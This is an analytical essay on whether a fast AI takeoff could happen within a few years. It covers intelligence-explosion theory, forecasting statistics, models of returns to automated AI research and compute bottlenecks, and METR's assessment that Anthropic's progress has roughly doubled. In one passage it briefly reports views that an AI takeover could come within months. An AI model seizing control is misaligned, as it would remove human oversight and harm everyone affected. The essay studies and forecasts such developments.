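# A fast AI takeoff within a few years: the evidence, how to update after a wrong forecast, and what reputation does to public predictions

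## What a fast takeoff would be, and what it means to forecast one

An AI takeoff is the passage from AI that roughly matches human researchers to AI far beyond them. It is fast if it takes months to a few years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think AI will take over the work of improving AI, with each improved system doing that work better than its predecessor, so that decades of progress happen in a year or two. Others expect AI to matter a great deal but to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. This old disagreement sharpened in November 2026, when forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small research group, moved their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027.

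### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The mechanism goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine "could design even better machines", and those could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

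Most of this argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show that a machine better than any human designer could improve on itself, because the next step up might be much harder than the last. It also doesn't establish how fast improvement would be. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns fits into two years. Few people would call it an explosion if each redesign instead took 50% longer than the one before, since the fifth alone would take about five years.

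Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, which counts against his sense of timing but does not weaken his argument about redesign.

The word "singularity" owes much of its present use to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and argued that progress will be much faster once something more intelligent than people drives it. He also argued that people living before the change have no good way to see past it, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge knew that the mathematician Stan Ulam had recalled John von Neumann talking decades earlier about an approaching singularity, but he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.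 Forecasting needs only a more modest definition, in which a singularity is a period when AI-driven change becomes so fast that forecasts from past trends stop working.

Vinge was more careful with dates than Good. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years, so Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. If he was wrong, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

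### Arrival, takeoff and effect on the world

"When will the singularity happen?" combines three questions. The first is when AI will reach some milestone, and a forecast of that date is called a timeline. The second is how fast AI will improve after the milestone, which is called the speed of takeoff. The third is how fast everything else will change as a result, including employment, medicine and war.

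METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, keeps the first two apart. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a date for the near-complete automation of AI research and development, and limits its claim to timelines. The model combines skills that would have to be separated to predict what happens next. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post on the November forecasts, lists other lengths of time that people confuse, including the time until AI has certain abilities, the time until it has some effect on the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

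Two milestones matter most in the current argument. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team working without AI. An SAR has to write the code for experiments and have what researchers call taste, meaning good judgment about which directions and experiments are worth the effort. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is beyond both. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional.

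All of these describe what AI could do, not what people will have done with it. Under the working definition in the *AI Futures Model*, for example, TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to do them all at once, and qualifies if it can do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI chips. Taken literally, TED-AI could exist before any employer had signed a contract for it, and while all the AI chips in America were enough to do only about a fifth of the remote jobs.

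A change of definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone whose timeline is only a few years long, according to Planned Obsolescence, the blog of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Cotra's milestone for the full automation of AI research is met if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. This resembles the definition of an SAR, but it compares AI alone with AI and people together, while the SAR definition compares AI alone with people alone. If AI alone worked as fast as the best human team, and the two together worked three times as fast, the company would have an SAR but would still lose two thirds of its speed by firing its technical staff.

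The problem is worse with surveys. The *AI Futures Model* reports a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. These dates are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two descriptions to mean the same thing.

### Early and slow, late and fast

A timeline does not determine a takeoff speed. AI could match the best human researchers in 2028 but not reach superintelligence until 2040, if most of the remaining gains need very large experiments and the chips for those experiments come only as quickly as factories can make them. In some runs of the *AI Futures Model*, an intelligence explosion starts, fizzles, and can't resume until more computing power is available.

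OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* sorted the possibilities for AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do almost everything people can) into a two-by-two table of early or late arrival and slow or fast takeoff. Many at the company thought early arrival with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. Part of their reasoning was about compute overhang, a stock of chips already installed that suddenly better software could put to use at once. That stock would be smaller if the software arrived sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* grants that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be safer still, in the abstract, but defends early arrival by arguing that it makes a slow takeoff more likely.

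The same reasoning implies that if AI arrives late, takeoff will be very fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, wrote in the *AI Futures Model* that part of him expects this. He reasons that if AI takes a long time to reach the threshold, huge amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably waste much of it, leaving room for easy efficiency gains. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a sudden takeoff for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* he predicts that a different and far more efficient kind of AI will emerge abruptly into a world that has not prepared for it. That could happen in 2045, after twenty years in which AI had seemed ordinary, and the delay would not make the takeoff any slower.

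In the simulations behind the *AI Futures Model*, unlike in the overhang argument, early arrival goes with a faster takeoff. Gains after full automation accelerate at least as steeply as in the group's older, more aggressive model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs in which AI masters coding in 2027. This is because the conditions that let AI speed up research before the milestone continue to help after it. Kokotajlo doubted this feature of his own group's model. Both effects may well be real, and nobody has shown which is larger.

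Counting from December 2026, "a fast takeoff within a few years" can reasonably be read to mean that an SAR arrives and AI goes far beyond human researchers by about the end of 2030. Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR sooner, in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if governments or companies do slow the work down, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong.

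### The normal trajectory is a forecast too

People who doubt a fast takeoff are also making a prediction, and quite a demanding one, though they often present their view as the absence of one. They expect a normal trajectory, in which AI matters greatly but changes the economy over decades. They should therefore expect that in 2030 most occupations still employ people in large numbers, growth in rich countries stays near the range of recent decades, and firms are still working out how to reorganise around tools they bought years before. They should expect the same in 2035, with more of the reorganising done.

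AI can keep improving on the normal trajectory, whereas in Vinge's picture of a future without a singularity, hardware levelled off and progress ended. Someone can accept that AI will prove hard theorems, write most software and even reach SAR next year, and still expect a normal trajectory if something outside AI research holds back further progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, says that people with long timelines usually dispute the step from SAR to TED-AI. They argue that AI would need data from fields other than AI research, which takes time to collect, so the economy would be automated long after AI research, even if SAR arrives soon.

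People can predict a normal trajectory, like a fast takeoff, with more or less confidence. Someone who is 90 per cent confident that the next ten years will look normal still leaves a one in ten chance of something else, which is a lot if that would be a takeoff.

### Median, mode and the long right tail

A forecast of when something will happen is best written as a set of probabilities spread over all the possible dates. Suppose a forecaster has the following view about when SAR will arrive.

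| Year of arrival | Chance of arriving then | Chance of having arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% |
| 2032 | 5% | 64% |
| 2033–2035 | 11% | 75% |
| 2036–2045 | 12% | 87% |
| Later, or never | 13% | 100% |

The mode is the most likely date, here 2027. The median is the date by which arrival is as likely as not, here late 2030, when the table's right-hand column passes 50%. The average is later still. If the final 13% had an average date of 2060, the average over the whole table would be about 2035, and if any of that 13% stood for "never", the average would be undefined.

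The mode and median differ because the distribution is skewed. An event can't happen in the past, but it can be late by any amount, so the probability is concentrated in the early years, with a long tail of later ones. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland put the full automation of coding at an AI company at 10% by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. His 10% date is five years before his median, and his 90% date is more than fifty years after it.

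Suppose a newspaper reports that the forecaster in the table "predicted 2027". This is true in one sense, since no other year in the table has a higher probability. But the forecaster gave an 82% chance that it would *not* happen in 2027, so they would expect the year to pass without it. If they then published a median of 2031, a headline could announce a four-year delay, even though their median had moved by only about one year.

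The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was set near the year its authors thought most likely for AGI (the mode), but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old mode with the date the new model gave when every input was set to its median value. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) called the comparison wrong, but conceded that the group had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The authors had moved their dates later, but the newspapers' comparison was the wrong way to measure by how much.

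A forecaster is calibrated if things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration describes many forecasts taken together, so a single result can seldom establish or refute it. The forecaster in the table gave SAR an 18% chance of arriving in 2027. If it does arrive then, the forecaster could still be well calibrated, because events with an 18% chance happen nearly one time in five. Calibration also isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on three days in ten, anyone can be calibrated by forecasting a 30% chance of rain every morning, but that doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. A takeoff would happen only once, so forecasters have to earn trust on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue. It is uncertain how far skill at those questions carries over to forecasting a takeoff.

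### Opinion at the end of 2026

People who follow AI closely give a wide range of forecasts, which have recently shifted towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz gives SAR in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people are sceptical. Tadepalli largely endorsed the evidence behind the November forecasts when it came out, but he now thinks that superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely and that people are changing their minds too quickly.

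## The argument that AI research could speed itself up

Good left open how much harder each redesign would be than the last, and economists have built models around that question. Most of the models concern the software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that make the next AI better, without needing more chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists two further loops that involve hardware. AI could improve chip technology, and it could help produce more chips. Both hardware loops have to wait for factories, while better software can be put to work on the next problem almost at once, so the case for a takeoff lasting only months depends mostly on software.

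The argument has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research makes better AI.
3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input holds the process back.

If AI can do AI research and more research helps, progress jumps to a faster pace when AI takes over the work. For the pace to keep rising after that, the gains from research must also grow faster than the difficulty of making further progress, and there must be no other bottleneck.

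### Millions of AI researchers

AI can already do some AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect it to do most of this research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. Since 2024, the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, has doubled about every three months. If that continues, by the middle of 2028 AI will be completing projects that would take an expert several months. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

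Once AI matches expert researchers, there could be far more AI researchers than the thousands of human ones that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about half a million tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could run 20 million AI researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be ten times too high or too low.

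The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's AI and that no chips will be used to serve customers. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, a single company would still have 200,000 AI researchers.

So many researchers might add less than their number suggests, because some teams would duplicate each other's work. Standard models allow for some duplication, but they assume that doubling the number of researchers always raises the pace of progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over,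 before better robots came out.

Trammell therefore adds a variable to the models for the technology used to divide up research and combine the results. If that technology improves as fast as the AI workforce grows, the models' usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the software improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

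AIs that do research should be easier to organise than people, since new copies start out knowing everything the old ones knew and can read each other's experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts this and thinks automation will probably still produce an explosion, but he objects to how confidently people predict when it will happen. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, and find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

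### Why each doubling might come sooner than the last

For the third premise, let S be software efficiency, or how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be cumulative research, or all the research done on the problem so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles each time R doubles, so S grows as R^r.

Doubling S requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research per year is proportional to S, so after each doubling the research also gets done twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

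time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

The outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes six months. The last row takes into account a later objection, about chips for experiments, and includes a quantity *a* that is explained there.

| Case | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
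|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 71% as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| r = 1 | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.5 years |
| r = 0.5 | twice as long | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15.5 years |
| r = 2, a = 0.4 | 7% longer | 6, 6.4, 6.9, 7.4, 7.9 | nearly 3 years |

At r = 2 the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take under 21 months in total, or 6 ÷ (1 − 0.707). Physical limits would stop the series, because a chip can do only so many operations a second and every useful program needs at least some. The calculation shows how progress could accelerate for a while, but it can't be used to estimate where progress would stop.

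The most common objection to the third premise is that ideas get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad makes it in a paper outlined in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, using the history of computer chips as an example, and concludes that an explosion is unlikely unless stronger evidence turns up. He is right that ideas get harder to find. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before, but progress still accelerates because the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Advances by human researchers did not multiply the workforce in this way. A better chip did not double the number of chip designers, and Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow a hundredfold.

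### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every six months while the research workforce doubled every nine, r would be 1.5. Estimating r is difficult because hardly anyone has kept good records of either efficiency or effort.

The best records come from Stockfish, a free chess engine whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how much each improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts these improvements into equivalent amounts of computing time and uses the number of tests as its measure of effort. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At 0.83, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, though a true value slightly above 1 would also fit the data.

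Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Its median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but none of the results was statistically significant. Each estimate relied on a single average growth rate for efficiency and on a count of authors publishing in the field. Its median for the American economy as a whole was only about 0.25, so the returns to research seem unusually high in software.

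*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group where Tom Davidson works on takeoff, reached a more confident conclusion. It gathers estimates of how long AI efficiency has taken to double: 15 or 16 months for image recognition, four to six months for translation, and about eight months (range five to 14) for training language models. The cost of running language models of equal quality had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought settled on a doubling time of six months for language models and judged that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1.

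Chan and colleagues use newer estimates, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last excludes values below 1. Using averages over the three areas and a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

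That calculation uses a more general model from the economics of growth, in which

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E^λ.

E is the research effort at a given moment, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, λ measures how much a larger effort speeds things up, and θ is a constant. In this model r is λ ÷ β. The simpler model behind the table sets λ to 1, so twice as many researchers do twice as much research. Chan and colleagues use an average λ of 1.40, so doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by about 2.6. That is hard to reconcile with the duplication that worries Trammell, and economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months, not 17. The difference isn't large, but it comes entirely from the value of λ, which the data barely constrain.

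A more serious weakness of all these estimates is that the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, and some of what looks like better software may have needed the extra chips to work. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed number of chips, r would be lower than the historical estimates. Most estimates also have errors in the other direction, because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat a more capable AI as just a larger number of AIs, even though one brilliant researcher may achieve what any number of mediocre ones can't.

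If human effort produced all past progress, the evidence makes it more likely than not that r is above 1. But the growth in chips could account for all of the excess over 1.

### Whether clever researchers can do without experiments

The main objection to the fourth premise is that AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, and experiments need chips. Similarly, a laboratory with a thousand times as many scientists and no more microscopes would get more done, because the scientists could plan each hour at the microscope very carefully, but it would not get a thousand times as much done.

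To put this into the model, suppose research per year is proportional to S^*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1 and the chips for experiments are fixed. Each doubling of S now multiplies the speed of research by 2^*a* rather than 2, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − *a*) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if r times *a* is above 1. At r = 2 and *a* = 0.4, the product is 0.8, and each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before.

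In the simplest economic version of the model, *a* is the share of research spending that goes to brainpower rather than to chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where compute takes about two thirds of that spending. That makes *a* one third and divides the effective returns by three, which puts them below 1 at the central estimates of r, 1.2 to 1.9. Each doubling would then take 14% to 41% longer than the last, and an explosion would need an r above 3.

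Even so, failing this test does not rule out a fast takeoff. If *a* is one third and the research workforce suddenly grows a thousandfold, research becomes ten times as fast, because ten is the cube root of a thousand, and a six-month doubling takes 18 days. At r = 1.9 the doublings then gradually slow down, but the first ten still take only about a year, compared with five years at the old pace. The test measures whether progress would keep accelerating without help, though people often quote it as a test of whether anything dramatic would happen.

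People also disagree about whether *a* is a fixed number. The dispute is over how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, and chips never become a hard limit. If it is below 1, as when each idea needs its own large experiment, each input is of little use without the other, so extra thinking soon adds almost nothing.

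In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying far more computing per researcher, that suggests computing can stand in for researchers. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion possible.

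They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the latest models, rather than just computing in general. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient software would not help, because it makes experiments and full-sized training runs cheaper in the same proportion. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as old ones accumulate, and in that case human researchers could have set one off by themselves.

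Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. If that proportion changed over the decade, both answers could be wrong. So the study makes clear which assumption the dispute depends on, but it can't settle the dispute.

Those who expect an explosion reply that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu's conclusion would not change if this advantage were fixed, but it would if AI kept getting better at predicting from small tests. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, because researchers already make some predictions from very small runs but small tests can also mislead.

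Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a middle case in which the elasticity is a little below 1, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress by at most about thirtyfold. One reply is that the ratio of researchers to chips has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which suggests that the true ceiling is higher. That reply is weaker if the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models. But even a thirtyfold ceiling would still allow a fast takeoff, since it would fit thirty years of progress at the current pace into one year.

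### The slowest step

Chips are one example of a more general problem, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law: the slowest unautomated step limits the whole. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s, the whole job goes faster by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The rest still takes ten days, so the project goes only ten times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, AI would have to do 99% of the work instantly.

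Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same reasoning to algorithms. An AI system uses many algorithms, and AI will probably improve some of them much sooner than others. It should do best where an answer takes few resources to check, such as whether a piece of code runs faster, and worse where checking takes many, such as whether a new design for the whole model is better. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the algorithms that have improved less take up most of the computing time. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a piece of code already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

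But Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while some research tasks still need humans. The limit rises with each task AI learns, and once AI can do them all, no human step is left. Chan and colleagues report a model of both software and hardware in which fast enough automation could in principle produce an explosion even while some tasks remain unautomated. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. The argument for a fast takeoff is therefore much stronger for AI that does all of AI research than for AI that does 95% of it.

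Even fully automated AI research would have to wait for training runs, and large ones can last three months or more. At r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the third doubling takes three months and the tenth takes eight days. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, the doublings after the third could not happen as fast as the table shows. Companies could partly avoid this delay by improving models they have already trained, or by using more efficient software to shorten the runs.

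Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. In the usual equations, any growth that keeps accelerating for long enough reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord proves that with distinct generations this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the generation time has a minimum, the curve never reaches infinity, however much each generation improves on the last.

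Ord's theorem weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because, as he says himself, infinite progress was never a realistic forecast. It does change the most plausible shape of a takeoff. He thinks the pace of progress might rise from that of human research to a much faster one set by machines and hold steady for a time, before progress levels off as the improvements run out. The speed of such a takeoff depends on the shortest practical generation time, and Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

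Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have got round this by training models on their own successful attempts. The same method suits AI research, where an AI can test a change and see whether it worked, but tests in biology are slower and more expensive.

### Davidson's models and a test for the loop

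Davidson has combined these pieces in two models of takeoff. The first, from 2023, covers everything that drives AI progress, including research on hardware, spending on chips and the gradual automation of research tasks. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which he wrote with Thomas Houlden in 2025, starts when AI can do all AI research, keeps the number of chips fixed, and models only software progress from that point. Davidson and Houlden describe it as the more careful treatment of that stage.

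The newer model depends on three numbers: how much faster progress becomes when AI first takes over, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Because nobody knows any of them well, the model is run many times with values drawn at random from ranges judged plausible. The range for the limits is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so the best possible software would be between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient as the software at the start.

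That wide range matters more for how far an explosion would go than for when it would end. The first million-fold improvement is about twenty doublings, and at r = 2 they take almost all of the series' 20.5 months. When r is closer to 1, the end date depends more on the limit.

Davidson and Houlden take what they call an intermediate view, expecting a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI overtakes the best scientists and engineers. They say their results depend a good deal on guesswork and subjective judgement. In November, Lifland and colleagues used, among other methods, a toy model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives within about a year if the software loop takes off.

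Cunningham and colleagues ask what someone would have to measure to know that the loop was sustaining itself. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research productivity from more capable AI, and the increase in capability from more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the score. They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8, differ by one point.

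Cunningham and colleagues use the engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them to calculate an average of about 9% per point over the sixteen points of progress since early 2025. They think the engineers overestimate that help. On these numbers, the loop was not yet sustaining itself. But the threshold depends on r, and would fall to about 10% if r were 1.5. They also believe the most recent points have been worth more than the early ones, which the 9% average doesn't show.

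## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on engineers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to much better evidence. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues drew on this conclusion for their forecasts. The public evidence is considerably stronger for the speedup itself than for AI being its cause.

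### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

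The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A confidence interval like this accounts for noise in the scores but not for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other ways, its estimates ran from 1.1, which would mean almost no speedup, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is the less trustworthy figure. METR's overall estimate was about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3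 times.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, he says, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it built the Mythos models, and otherwise rose as before. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a smaller acceleration, with a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits quite well.

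The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before, when AI did little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. So a new training method can nearly double the pace without a feedback loop. However, nearly all of METR's baseline period falls after that change, so the recent acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

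METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The acceleration came mostly from people working with AI, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

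Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic said its aim was to protect information that could help other AI developers. Even the full evidence might not have been conclusive, since METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

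Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

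### Why the uplift must be much larger than the change in pace

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to some past period. The pace of progress rises much less than uplift does, because progress depends on more than researchers' work.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines uplift strictly in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. An uplift of four means that a company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having all its technical employees do all their work four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. If programming takes up a quarter of a researcher's day and AI does it instantly, the uplift is only 1.33, no matter how much more code the researcher produces.

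Cotra calculates how much faster algorithms would have to improve for the pace of AI progress to double. Capabilities improve because companies use more training compute and find better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speedup has to come from better algorithms. Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast if they and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute two thirds.

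Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the uplift. An algorithmic speedup of 2.5 to 3 therefore needs an uplift of about six to nine. Cotra widens this range to between four and nine because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

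She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Because the human workforce isn't growing any faster than before, the uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace, and she guesses that it may now need to be about ten. She says this "lines up surprisingly well" with the figure of about 12 that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. But her calculation could have produced anything from four to well over ten, so its agreement with another uncertain number adds little evidence.

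### Asking researchers how much AI helps them

The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to report how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

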